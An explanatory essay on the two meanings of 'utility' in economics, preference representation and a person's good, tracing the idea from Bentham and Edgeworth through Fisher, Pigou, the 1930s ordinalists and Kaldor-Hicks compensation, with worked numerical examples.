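# Utility as a Representation of Preferences and Utility as a Person's Good

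## Two meanings of utility

In economics, "utility" means two things. It can mean a number that represents what a person prefers, so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it. It can also mean how good something is for a person. Both uses are common, and economists often write both as *u*. Welfare economics, which judges policies and states of affairs as better or worse, draws on both. Critics, including the philosopher and former economist John Broome, think that economists often move from the first meaning to the second without giving a reason.

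A three-line argument brings out the problem:

1. People choose what maximises their utility.
2. A person's utility is what is good for her.
3. So people choose what is best for them.

If "utility" has the first meaning throughout, line 1 is close to true by definition. Options higher in the person's ranking get higher numbers, so if she chooses the option she ranks highest, she also chooses the one with the highest number. (This assumes that her ranking is consistent enough to number, and that she chooses the option she ranks highest among those she thinks she can have.) But line 2 then equates a record of her ranking with her good, and nothing in the definition supports that.

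If "utility" has its second meaning, a person's good, line 2 is trivial, but line 1 becomes the bold psychological claim that people reliably pick what is best for them. Someone who stays up half the night before an exam seems to be a counterexample.

Each line of the argument is plausible on some reading of "utility", but the reading differs between lines, and the conclusion follows only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout. The argument can still work if someone adds a bridge premise, a claim that connects what people prefer with what is good for them. Such a premise may be reasonable, but it needs its own defence, and it is easy to overlook because the same word is used for both meanings.

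Separate names help distinguish the two meanings. *Representational utility* is only the number that records a preference. *Welfare* is what is good for a person, also called her well-being or her good.

### Utility as a record of a ranking

Representational utility starts from a preference ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking of options. The ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z.

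Even the way preferences are written in symbols makes it easy to confuse them with welfare. In a standard graduate textbook, Mas-Colell and colleagues tell students to read the symbol for the preference ranking as "at least as good as". The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, finds this surprising, since the axioms are supposed to describe preferences and not judgements of goodness. He recommends the more literal reading that the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

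Few economists think that real people meet both conditions all the time. The options also need a fuller description than ordinary speech gives them. Hausman has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such, because his preference depends on whether he is eating cereal at seven in the morning or has just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon. Completeness is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality, since it does not seem irrational to find two options impossible to compare. Transitivity is easier to defend. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and starts with z. She should be willing to pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. She would then have z again, after paying three fees.

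If someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no assignment of numbers can represent her preferences, because the number for x would have to be higher than itself. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025), a mathematical paper, asks under what conditions each alternative can be assigned a real number so that preferred alternatives get higher numbers. It calls this the representation problem and treats it as the central problem of decision theory.

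For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to represent a person's preferences. Hausman shows this with an example in which Jill lists her options on lined paper. She puts preferred options on higher lines, and options between which she is indifferent on the same line. Completeness guarantees every option a place on the page, and transitivity ensures that no option needs two places. Any numbers assigned to the lines are then a utility function for Jill, provided that higher lines get higher numbers.

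When the set of options is infinite, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a utility function exists. The economist Gerard Debreu proved the standard result for this case, the ordinal representation theorem, in 1959. If a person's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and the set of options meets a technical condition, then a continuous utility function represents the ranking, and any other function that keeps the same order represents it equally well. Continuity rules out certain jumps in the ranking. If a series of options, each ranked at least as high as y, closes in on a limiting option, then that option must also rank at least as high as y. Likewise, if each option in the series ranks no higher than y, the limiting option must rank no higher than y.

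Hausman's example of someone who violates continuity is Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, no utility function can represent her ranking. It would have to assign each level of fuel efficiency its own interval of numbers, running from the slowest car at that level to the quickest, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. But there are more levels of fuel efficiency than fractions, since the fractions can be listed one by one and the levels cannot. Helen's preferences are still definite, and some cars may well be better for her than others, so having a utility function is different from having a good.

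The theorem's last clause, that any function with the same order will do, has the most consequences for welfare. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences. So do 100, 2 and 1. In the first numbering the step from B up to A is the same size as the step from C up to B; in the second it is 98 times as large. Since both numberings are correct, and correct about the same preferences, the size of the steps carries no information. One cannot read off that she likes A *much* more than B, or that gaining A would do more for her than losing B would cost her. Economists call a scale of this kind ordinal, as opposed to a cardinal scale, on which ratios of differences mean something. (Expected utility theory obtains a cardinal scale from preferences between gambles, and whether that scale measures amounts of good is a separate dispute.)

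In this sense, an option's utility indicates only where the option sits in a person's preference ranking. Hausman stresses that utility so understood "is not something people seek or accumulate". Suppose Jill takes a banana when she could have had an apple. She does so because she prefers the banana, and her taste or hunger may explain that preference. Saying that the banana "has more utility" adds no further explanation, because it means only that she ranks the banana above the apple.

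On Hausman's account, calling someone a "utility maximiser" means only that she does not rank any available option above the one she chooses. It does not imply that she is greedy or single-mindedly after a particular thing. Suppose a woman spends her holiday nursing a sick neighbour, even though she knows that a fortnight by the sea would do her more good. If she prefers the nursing, all things considered, she maximises her representational utility by staying, although her welfare, by her own estimate, is lower than it could have been. This is possible because preferences in economic theory take in everything that bears on a person's choice, including her concern for other people.

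### Utility as a person's good

The second meaning comes into play when economists evaluate policies. They commonly do this with a social welfare function, written

W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

in which u₁ is the first person's utility, u₂ the second person's, and so on through a population of n people. The function takes in all these utilities and returns one number for the whole state of affairs, and a better state of affairs is supposed to get a higher number. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, points to the vocabulary that surrounds the simplest version. When W just adds up the utilities, economists call it utilitarian. But what utilitarians add up, when they judge how good a state of affairs is, is people's well-being. So each u here must be a person's well-being.

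We can reach the same result by trying the alternative, using numbers that merely represent people's rankings. Suppose Ann prefers policy A to B and B to C, Ben has the opposite preferences, and the social welfare function W adds their numbers.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ann, renumbered | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 101 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

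With the first numbering, the three policies tie. With the second, A wins easily, although Ann's preferences have not changed. If Ben's number for C is changed to 100 instead, C wins. The same problem arises if W depends only on the lower of the two people's numbers, rather than their sum. With the original numbers, this W ranks B first, because the lower number is 2 under B and 1 under the other two policies. Adding ten to each of Ann's numbers leaves her preferences unchanged, but W then ranks C first.

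A policy's goodness cannot depend on which of several equally correct numberings an economist chose. So if W is to rank policies by goodness, the numbers in it must measure something about Ann and Ben beyond the order of their preferences, and the obvious candidate is how well their lives go for them. Adding the numbers also requires amounts of welfare that can be compared between people. Broome remarks that economists sometimes deny that anyone can make such comparisons, which surprises him. That denial raises doubts about whether economists can find the numbers to put into the function, but the u's must still measure more than the order of preferences.

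According to Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, the word came to mean a person's good within economics itself, and it kept that meaning after economists also began using it for the representation of preferences. Using "utility" for welfare is therefore not just a careless mistake.

Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, warns against reading "good for a person" too narrowly. People say that exercise is good for you even if you hate it, and in that prudential sense mere fun does not count. The sense that matters for welfare is wider and covers anything worth having. If kayaking thrills you more than mountain climbing does, then kayaking may be better for you, even if it brings no later benefit.

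That settles the meaning of the phrase and leaves open which things are in fact good for people. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, follows a common classification of the answers into three families:

- Mental state theories hold that a person is well off to the extent that she has experiences of certain kinds, such as pleasure or happiness.
- Preference satisfaction theories hold that she is well off to the extent that her own preferences are satisfied.
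- Objective list theories hold that she is well off to the extent that she has certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not she prefers them or enjoys them.

In this literature, a preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied. If someone prefers that a distant forest survive, and it does, her preference is satisfied even if she never learns that it did.

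Only preference satisfaction theories define welfare in terms of preference. If a mental state theory or an objective list theory is true, a person can prefer what leaves her worse off, and how often she does so is a question of fact. If a preference satisfaction theory were true, the order of Jill's list would also be the order of what is better for her. But the numbers beside the lines would still be arbitrary, so they would not measure *how much* better off the banana leaves her.

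### Making welfare and indicating it

One can believe that preference and welfare go together for two different reasons. On the constitutive view, which is the preference satisfaction theory proper, a person's welfare consists in having her preferences satisfied. Broome states this view in two parts. First, A is better for a person than B if and only if she prefers A to B. Second, her preferring A is what makes A better for her. The second part matters because one could accept the first for the opposite reason, thinking that people take care to find out what is better for them and form their preferences to match.

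That opposite reason leads to the evidential view, on which preferences are fallible signs of welfare and do not constitute it. Fumagalli cites a version by Hausman and Michael McPherson, on which people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. Either condition can fail. The woman nursing her neighbour does not meet the first, because she is not seeking her own benefit.

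Broome gives an example in which the second fails. He brushed his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he believed that this was good for them. Then his dentist began to hint that so much brushing was wearing them out. If the dentist is right, Broome preferred what was worse for him. On the evidential view, his preference was a sign of what was good for him, but the sign was wrong because he was misinformed. The plainest constitutive view, which goes by whatever preferences a person actually has, implies that thorough brushing really was better for him for as long as he preferred it. Broome takes cases like this to show that this plain view is false, and doubts that anyone really believes it.

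Defenders of the constitutive view usually respond by counting only improved preferences. Fumagalli distinguishes informed versions, which count the preferences a person can form on accurate information and with considered judgement, from ideal versions, which count those she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Either version can deal with the toothbrushing example, since Broome would presumably prefer a lighter brush if he knew the effect on his enamel. But this change weakens the link to behaviour. People choose according to the preferences they have now, mistakes included, so line 1 of the argument concerns those preferences, while line 2 would have to concern the improved ones.

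Some welfare economists try to avoid this issue. Fumagalli reports that they claim to posit no substantive relation between preference and welfare, and to use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. This position is consistent and makes the three-line argument harmless, but the argument's conclusion is then no longer about what is good for people. "People choose what is best for them" means that people choose what they prefer, and a policy that raises welfare is one that gives people outcomes they rank higher. A government deciding whether to adopt the policy would still have to ask why that is worth doing.

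## Utility from Bentham to Pigou, 1789 to 1920

In plain English "utility" means usefulness, as Broome notes, and its first technical meaning was a particular kind of usefulness. Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, defined it as the property in any object by which it tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", or to prevent their opposites, for the party whose interest is in question. He added that for his purpose all five words mean the same thing. On this definition utility is a property of objects. A coat's utility is its tendency to keep its wearer from being cold and miserable, not the pleasure the wearer gets as a result.

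Bentham, a philosopher and legal reformer, wanted a standard for judging laws. Under his principle of utility, a measure deserves approval so far as it tends to increase the happiness of the people it affects, and he took the interest of a community to be the sum of its members' interests. In private he was less sure that different people's happiness could be added. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, in an encyclopedia article on utility, cites a manuscript in which Bentham compares this to adding twenty apples to twenty pears. Bentham kept adding people's happiness because he thought political reasoning could not proceed otherwise.

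Bentham also came to dislike the word "utility". In an 1822 note he complained that it does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had kept people from accepting his principle.

In the first paragraph of his book, Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure show us what we ought to do and also determine what we shall do. The first claim is ethical and the second is psychological. Together they serve as a bridge premise. Anyone who accepts both can argue from people's behaviour to their good, because pleasure is both what moves them and what is good for them.

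### Utility as an amount of pleasure

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the English economist William Stanley Jevons treated economics as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain" and described its problem as how to maximise pleasure. In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange*, he denied that utility is an intrinsic quality of a thing and said that it depends on the people who need the thing. According to Georgescu-Roegen, "utility" from Jevons on meant the sum of the pleasure that using a thing gives and the pain that it prevents.

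Jevons wanted to explain prices, which utility in the old sense could not do. Corn is as useful after a good harvest as in a famine, as the economist W. F. Lloyd had pointed out in 1833, yet its price is very different. Water is more useful than diamonds and much cheaper. Jevons therefore separated the total pleasure a person gets from a commodity from the pleasure that a little more of it would add, which economists now call its marginal utility. The more she already has, the less a further portion usually adds. Someone with plenty of water gets a great deal of pleasure from water as a whole but almost none from the next cup, so she will pay almost nothing for it.

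An example with invented numbers shows how this explains demand. Suppose a man's first loaf of the week gives him 10 units of pleasure, and the next four give him 8, 6, 4 and 2. A dollar spent on anything else gives him 5. If bread costs a dollar a loaf, he buys three loaves, because a fourth would give him only 4 units and he could get 5 by spending the dollar elsewhere. At a dollar fifty he buys two, and at fifty cents he buys four. The amounts of pleasure determine how much he buys at each price, and they also measure how much good the bread does him. At a dollar a loaf, his three loaves give him 24 units of pleasure, 9 more than the 15 he would have got by spending the three dollars elsewhere.

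Francis Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, went furthest in this direction. He described man as a "pleasure machine" and took as his unit of pleasure the smallest increase a person can notice, an idea from the experimental psychology of his day. An amount of utility was then the number of these units multiplied by their duration. He asked readers to imagine a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would register "the height of pleasure experienced by an individual" from moment to moment.

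Edgeworth used this one quantity in two branches of his theory. In the "economical calculus" each person pursues his own greatest utility, and the task is to work out what bargains people will strike. In the "utilitarian calculus" the aim is the greatest total utility, which requires comparing one person's pleasure with another's. Edgeworth imagined handing out wealth in small portions, each to whoever would get the most extra pleasure from it. The first portions go to the people with the greatest capacity for pleasure. As their holdings grow, each further portion adds less to their pleasure, until it would add more to the pleasure of people with the next highest capacity, who then begin to receive portions too. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and people of greater capacity end up with more. This result depends on the same falling curve that determines when the man in the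 example stops buying bread.

### When desire and benefit have the same measure

One number can represent a person's preferences and also measure her good only if she desires things in proportion to the pleasure she expects from them, and gets the pleasure she expects. The second condition matters because a shopper acts on a forecast, which she bases on her memory of earlier pleasures. Georgescu-Roegen points out that economic choice is seldom like deciding, halfway through a cup of coffee, whether to have more.

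Demand depends only on desire. If the numbers 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 stand for how strongly the man wants each loaf, he buys the same amount as before, however much satisfaction the bread gives him. An economist can therefore infer the strength of his desires from his purchases, but to infer how much he benefits, she has to assume something about the proportion between desire and satisfaction.

That proportion need not be one to one, but it must be the same for everything he might buy. Suppose he would buy whiskey exactly as he buys bread, three bottles at a dollar each, and compare three cases.

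| | Every purchase satisfies in full | Every purchase satisfies by half | Only whiskey satisfies by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of desire for three bottles | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Satisfaction from them | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Satisfaction he gives up elsewhere | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Net effect on him | +9 | +4.5 | −3 |

His purchases are the same in all three cases. In the second, everything disappoints him equally, and buying the whiskey still leaves him better off. In the third, buying it leaves him worse off, but an observer could not tell this from his purchases.

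Economists did not always distinguish between the quantities they called utility. In *Principles of Economics*, a textbook that a generation of economists studied, Alfred Marshall wrote that utility is "correlative to Desire or Want", and he measured desire by the price a person will pay. In the first edition, of 1890, he also used "utility" to mean pleasure.

### New words for what people want

The American economist Irving Fisher decided to do without pleasure altogether. In his doctoral thesis he protested against the "foisting of Psychology upon Economics", as Dimand (2023) recounts in *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*, and he named Edgeworth among the offenders. (Edgeworth took it well. He gave the thesis an enthusiastic review and invited Fisher to Oxford.)

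Fisher's thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), rests on a single postulate about people: "Each individual acts as he desires." Fisher defined a thing's utility by what a given person prefers at a given time, so it is representational utility.

This gives only an order, and Fisher wanted amounts as well, so he compared both goods with a third commodity. Suppose a man regards a little extra bread as worth three extra grains of sugar, and a little extra milk as worth one. Then the extra bread has three times the utility of the extra milk, provided he starts with the same stock of sugar in both comparisons. (Fisher made the increments infinitely small, so that the third grain counts for as much as the first.) Nobody has to ask how the bread feels to eat. But the result measures how much the man wants the bread, and Fisher did not claim that it measured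 anything else.

His reason was that economists could then stay out of several old disputes, such as whether pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and whether duty can move people independently of pleasure. Fisher thought a theory of prices could leave these questions open, though he did not consider them meaningless. On his definition, the woman who spends her holiday nursing a neighbour gets more utility from nursing than from the seaside, whether she does it for pleasure or out of duty.

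Fisher thought the word "utility" was too closely associated with pleasure, whereas Bentham had worried that it was not associated closely enough. Fisher called the word the heritage of Bentham's theory of pleasures and pains, and suggested that "desirability" would mislead people less.

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who later helped to rebuild the theory of demand on the order of preferences alone, proposed the word "ophelimity" in 1896. It meant a thing's capacity to satisfy a need or desire, legitimate or not. In ordinary speech, "useful" is the opposite of "harmful", but harmful things such as weapons and addictive drugs also have a price. A drug has ophelimity for an addict because he craves it, even if it is ruining him. Pareto wanted to keep "utility" for what really benefits people, which economists would still need to study when they planned improvements. "Ophelimity" was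 an odd choice of name, since it comes from a Greek word meaning "beneficial".

A quarter of a century after his thesis, Fisher (1918) returned to the problem in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It is Used to Denote?* He observed that beginners and the general public find it hard to call an overcoat no more useful than a necklace, or a grindstone no more useful than a roulette wheel. Economists had also begun to write about "public utilities", such as waterworks, and so had to discuss the marginal utility of a public utility. This might mean how highly the local political bosses valued it, which could differ greatly from how well it served the public.

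By then Fisher had doubts about "desirability" too, although he had used it in most of his books. A desirable thing sounds like one that people ought to desire, but economists explaining prices would have to call whiskey and prostitution desirable. He proposed "wantability" instead, with the "wantab" as its unit. People want trivial and evil things as well as good ones, and an explanation of price depends only on the fact that they want them.

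None of these words caught on. Fisher thought "ophelimity" failed because a coined word has no familiar associations, which keeps it free of misleading ones but also makes it too weak to displace a word already in use. He hoped "wantability" would succeed because it was only half coined. Yet by 1927, as Dimand shows, Fisher himself preferred to write "want-for-one-more".

Another reason was probably that economists who believed desire and satisfaction nearly always go together had little need for separate words. Even Fisher did not always distinguish the two. In one sentence of *The Nature of Capital and Income* (1906), he explained the value of a service by both its desirability and the satisfactions that people expect from it.

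### Pigou on desire and satisfaction

Arthur Cecil Pigou, Marshall's successor at Cambridge, did distinguish the two in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The difference matters more in a book about welfare than in a theory of prices. Pigou had already written in 1912 that welfare "means the same thing as good", as Aldrich (2023) reports in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*. In the 1920 book he concentrated on economic welfare, roughly the part of welfare that one can relate to "the measuring rod of money".

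The rod directly measures desire. The amount a person will pay for something indicates how much she wants it, and Pigou warned that the intensity of a desire need not always be proportional to the satisfaction from fulfilling it. *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Pigou 1951) gave two reasons why the proportion can vary. The first is that people make mistakes about what will satisfy them. The second, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had observed, is that the pleasures that stir the will most strongly are not always the ones a person judges to be greatest. The second reason would apply even to someone who forecast her pleasures perfectly. Pigou complained that some economists had used "utility" for both satisfaction and what he called "desiredness", and he kept the word for satisfaction.

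Pigou drew the distinction but judged it unimportant for the most part. This is easiest to accept for goods like bread, which people buy often and for their own use, because they have had many chances to learn what these goods do for them. It is harder to accept for the addictive drugs that had troubled Pareto.

Much of Pigou's economics depends on the assumption that meeting stronger wants brings greater satisfaction. He argued that moving income from a rich person to a poor one raises economic welfare except in very special circumstances, because the poor person can then satisfy more intense wants than the ones the rich person gives up. This argument fails if meeting the more intense wants does not bring more satisfaction. Pigou considered and rejected one such objection, that someone whose income suddenly rises may squander the money on exciting pleasures and end up with less satisfaction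 than before. Later economists who turned against his welfare economics mainly objected instead that nobody can compare satisfactions between people.

Pigou made one large exception, for choices between the present and the distant future. People tend to want a present pleasure more than an equal and equally certain future one. He attributed this to a defective "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they will be. Someone who wants next year's pleasures only half as much as this year's will give up 10 units of satisfaction next year for 6 units this year. Her choice follows her desires but leaves her with 4 fewer units over the two years.

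People also die, and somebody else may get the benefit of what they save. Pigou concluded from these two facts that people are likely to save too little and to use up exhaustible resources too quickly for the general interest. He therefore held a presumption against taxes that fall especially on saving and in favour of state action to conserve natural resources. He wrote that the government is "the trustee for unborn generations" and should protect the future against both our irrational discounting and our preference for ourselves over our descendants.

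Only the discounting separates a person's desires from her own satisfaction. A landowner who fells his forest at thirty and deeply regrets it at fifty has misjudged his own good. If he fells it at seventy and spends the money, he may have judged his own good correctly, and the loss falls on people not yet born.

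## The ordinalist revolution of the 1930s

Pigou's case for redistribution assumed that satisfaction comes in amounts and that an economist can compare a rich person's amount with a poor person's. During the 1930s most economists gave up both assumptions and rebuilt the theory of demand on how people rank their options, a change that historians call the ordinalist revolution. But they kept giving policy advice and describing people as better or worse off.

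### Demand without amounts of utility

The ordinalists' main tool was the indifference curve, which Pareto had borrowed from Edgeworth. On a diagram with loaves of bread along one axis and pints of milk along the other, each point is a bundle of the two, and an indifference curve joins bundles that a person ranks equally. Hicks (1939), in *Value and Capital*, explains the curves as the contour lines of a surface whose height is utility. Pareto discovered that economists can use the contour lines without measuring the heights. To work out what someone will buy, they draw the line of bundles that use up her income at current prices and find the point where it touches the highest curve, which requires knowing which curves are higher but not how much higher.

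Pareto made this discovery late and never rebuilt the rest of his theory around it. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, set out to finish the work. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen belonged to a group at the London School of Economics that Lionel Robbins led. (The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky had published much the same theory in an Italian journal in 1915, but Hicks had not yet read him.)

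An example shows what they had to discard. Suppose the function u = xy represents Maria's preferences, where x is loaves of bread and y is pints of milk. She has $12, and bread costs $3 a loaf and milk $1 a pint. She buys two loaves and six pints, because their product, 12, is the highest she can afford. One loaf and nine pints would give 9, as would three loaves and three pints.

As long as she has some of each good, squaring the function or taking its logarithm leaves every bundle in the same order, so all three functions represent the same preferences and predict the same purchases. But they give different values for the marginal utility of bread, the utility that a little more bread would add.

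| | xy | x²y² | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal utility of bread | y | 2xy² | 1/x |
| Marginal utility of milk | x | 2x²y | 1/y |
| First divided by second | y/x | y/x | y/x |
| Marginal utility of bread as she gets more bread | constant | rises | falls |

If Maria keeps six pints of milk and goes from one loaf to four, each extra loaf adds 6 units of utility on the first function. The three extra loaves add 108, 180 and 252 units on the second, and 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 on the third. We could not tell from her purchases which of these sets of numbers is correct.

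The ratio y/x is the same in every column because it describes Maria's preferences. It is the rate at which extra milk would just make up for losing a little bread. A small loss of bread lowers her utility by the amount lost times the marginal utility of bread, and a small gain of milk raises it by the amount gained times the marginal utility of milk. These changes cancel when the milk gained divided by the bread lost equals the marginal utility of bread divided by the marginal utility of milk. Hicks and Allen named this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. At two loaves and six pints it is three pints a loaf, which is also the ratio of the prices. If her marginal rate of substitution differed from the price ratio, she could reach a higher indifference curve by buying more of one good and less of the other.

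So diminishing marginal utility has no meaning for a preference ordering. When Marshall stated the law in *Principles of Economics*, he explained total utility as "total pleasure or other benefit", and the law may well be true of benefit. But an economist cannot infer it from Maria's purchases and does not need it to explain them.

Hicks and Allen replaced diminishing marginal utility with a condition on the shape of indifference curves. Two loaves and six pints of milk, three loaves and four pints, and four loaves and three pints all lie on one of Maria's indifference curves, since the number of loaves times the number of pints is 12 in each case. She would give up two pints for a third loaf, but only one for a fourth. This is true on all three utility functions. Hicks justified the condition by considering where a shopper would stop trading. If she were willing to give up more milk for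 each extra loaf as she got more bread, then at a point where that rate equalled the price ratio, she could still do better by making a larger swap.

Economists also had to abandon the older definition of complementary goods. Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. The result of that test depends on which function is used to represent the same preferences. Bread and milk are complementary if Maria's preferences are represented by xy, unrelated if they are represented by its logarithm, and competing if they are represented by −1/(xy).

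Hicks was careful about how much this proved. If someone has other grounds for believing in amounts of satisfaction, he wrote, nothing in the theory counts against her, and she is entitled to be a utilitarian in her economics. His reason for leaving the amounts out was Occam's razor, since economists could explain markets without them. (Paul Samuelson was already trying to go further and work from choices alone.)

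### Redistribution and comparisons between people

The old argument for redistribution rested on the diminishing marginal utility of money. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard (1956) calls this argument the favourite demonstration of the "old welfare economics", which Edgeworth and Pigou had fully developed.

Suppose Rosa has the same preferences as Maria but has $36 to Maria's $12. Rosa buys six loaves and eighteen pints. The government then takes $12 from Rosa and gives it to Maria, so that each has $24 and buys four loaves and twelve pints. Here are their total utilities under three functions, each of which correctly represents both women's preferences.

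| | xy | √(xy) | ln(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 120 | 13.86 | 7.17 |
| After the transfer | 96 | 13.86 | 7.74 |

An economist who adds up the products will oppose the transfer, one who adds up the logarithms will favour it, and one who adds up the square roots will be indifferent. A plausible reason to choose the logarithm is that money benefits people less as they get richer. But this is a claim about benefit, and the evidence for it has to come from something other than the order of their preferences.

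Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected to a different part of the argument. Even if each person's satisfaction came in definite amounts, adding different people's satisfactions would require a common scale. Economists can explain trade without such a scale, because a shopper compares bread with the other things she could buy and nobody has to compare her satisfaction with the baker's.

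Edgeworth had believed that some people get more satisfaction than others from the same income. Robbins argued that if someone claimed this, "we could not show he was wrong in any objective sense", and we could not show that we were right either (1935 edition, quoted in Davis (1990), *Cooter and Rappoport on the Normative*). Nor can an economist who assumes that Rosa and Maria have equal capacities for satisfaction be shown to be right or wrong. Robbins concluded that the case for redistribution rests on an ethical assumption, which economics can neither supply nor refute.

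This is weaker than saying that such comparisons are meaningless. A writer for the online magazine Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not call them meaningless in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 comment on the economist Roy Harrod. Robbins called the practical implications of his disagreement with Harrod very slender. A person can think that a hungry child gains more from a meal than a banker does, and vote accordingly, while denying that economic theory has established it.

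Some economists still reject even the weaker claim. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that demand theory doesn't need comparisons between people, but argues that questions about distribution can't be answered without them. To help make these comparisons, he returns to Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice.

Hicks sided with Robbins. *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks 1939) likens the economist to someone trying to take a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone who combines their readings has to give each thermometer a weight, and equal weights are only one possible choice. Hicks added that Marshall and Pigou had not followed their own principles, because they added up benefits in money without allowing for the fact that a dollar should count for more if it goes to a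 poor person.

### A new meaning for "better off"

Hicks and Allen removed marginal utility from the theory of demand but kept the vocabulary of welfare. They defined the marginal rate of substitution as the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a little of another. He would be "worse off" with less and "better off" with more. Since their theory contains only bundles and indifference curves, "better off" can only mean "on a higher indifference curve".

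They used the phrase in the same way to analyse price changes. When bread becomes cheaper, a shopper substitutes it for other goods, and she is also better off, as if her income had risen. Both effects usually lead her to buy more bread. But a very poor family may buy less bread, because it can now afford to replace some of the bread with better food.

"Better off" is harmless as a technical term for being on a higher indifference curve. Taken in its ordinary sense, though, it implies that a fall in the price of heroin benefits an addict, since he can now reach a higher curve. Pareto had coined the word "ophelimity" to separate the satisfaction of a person's desires from what is good for him.

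Economists found it harder to keep the ordinary meaning of "utility" out of policy advice. By 1939 some held that such advice depends on the adviser's own values and has no place in economic science. Hicks admitted that he would have agreed not long before, but he feared this attitude would lead to "the euthanasia of our science". He looked for judgements an economist could make without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

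He found them in changes that benefit some people and damage nobody. On what economists now call the Pareto criterion, one state of affairs is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. In a 1942 article, Lange expressed this using lists of utilities, with one number for each person. One list is greater than another if at least one person's number is greater and nobody's is smaller. Renumbering anyone's utilities without changing their order doesn't affect which list is greater, so the criterion works with ordinal utility.

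However, the criterion settles very little. Hicks defined an optimum as a state in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. He noted that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. Rosa and Maria could have incomes of $36 and $12 in one optimum and $24 each in another, and the criterion does not rank the two.

Even this modest criterion contains a bridge premise if "better off" means "has more welfare". The economist knows only that someone prefers the new state and nobody prefers the old one. Suppose an employer lets a woman move her holiday so that she can nurse her sick neighbour instead of going to the seaside. She and the neighbour prefer the new arrangement and the employer does not mind, so the change meets the criterion. Yet the woman thinks she would have been better off at the seaside.

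Hicks partly saw the problem. He called a change of this sort an increase in economic welfare, but added in the same sentence that it was "better" to call it an increase in the efficiency of the economy as a means of satisfying wants. The second description follows from facts about preference, but it leaves open whether satisfying the wants does anyone good. Hicks did not keep to it, and ended the article by claiming a place in economic theory for welfare economics, which he identified with Edgeworth's "Utilitarian Calculus", the search for the greatest total pleasure.

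### Compensation and willingness to pay

Almost every policy harms somebody. When Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, ending Britain's tariffs on imported grain, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call this a gain for the whole community only if they treated the people affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need to compare people's satisfaction, only to show that the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off than before. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes him as adding that whether the landowners should actually be compensated is a political question, on which an economist, as an economist, has little to say.

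Hicks adopted the same test later that year. In an invented example of the test, Clara buys bread and would pay up to $100 to have the tariff repealed. Leo grows grain and would need at least $60 to compensate him for the repeal.

1. Clara would rather have the repeal and pay $70 than keep the tariff.
2. Leo would rather have the repeal and receive $70 than keep the tariff.
3. So if Clara paid Leo $70, both would be better off than under the tariff.
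4. So the repeal is an improvement, whether or not she pays him.

Lines 1 and 2 are about preferences. The claim about welfare first appears in line 3, where "would rather have" becomes "would be better off". This step is valid if "better off" only means "on a higher indifference curve". Otherwise it needs a premise linking preference to welfare, for example that Clara and Leo are each thinking of their own good and judging it correctly.

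Line 4 needs another assumption. If Clara keeps her money, Leo is worse off, even though she could have paid him. Calling the repeal an improvement in that case assumes that a gain worth $100 to Clara outweighs a loss worth $60 to Leo. But if Clara is rich and Leo lives on the income from his field, the $60 may matter more to him than the $100 does to her. Treating their dollars as equal is a choice of weights, like the equal weights in Hicks's thermometer example. Davis notes that in 1941 Hicks nonetheless called a change that passes this test an "unequivocal improvement".

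Hicks wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensating those it harmed, although he did not think losers should always receive compensation. His reason was that earlier reforms had left so many victims that sound policies had got a bad name. If the best available way of paying compensation would itself reduce production, he thought economists should count that against the reform.

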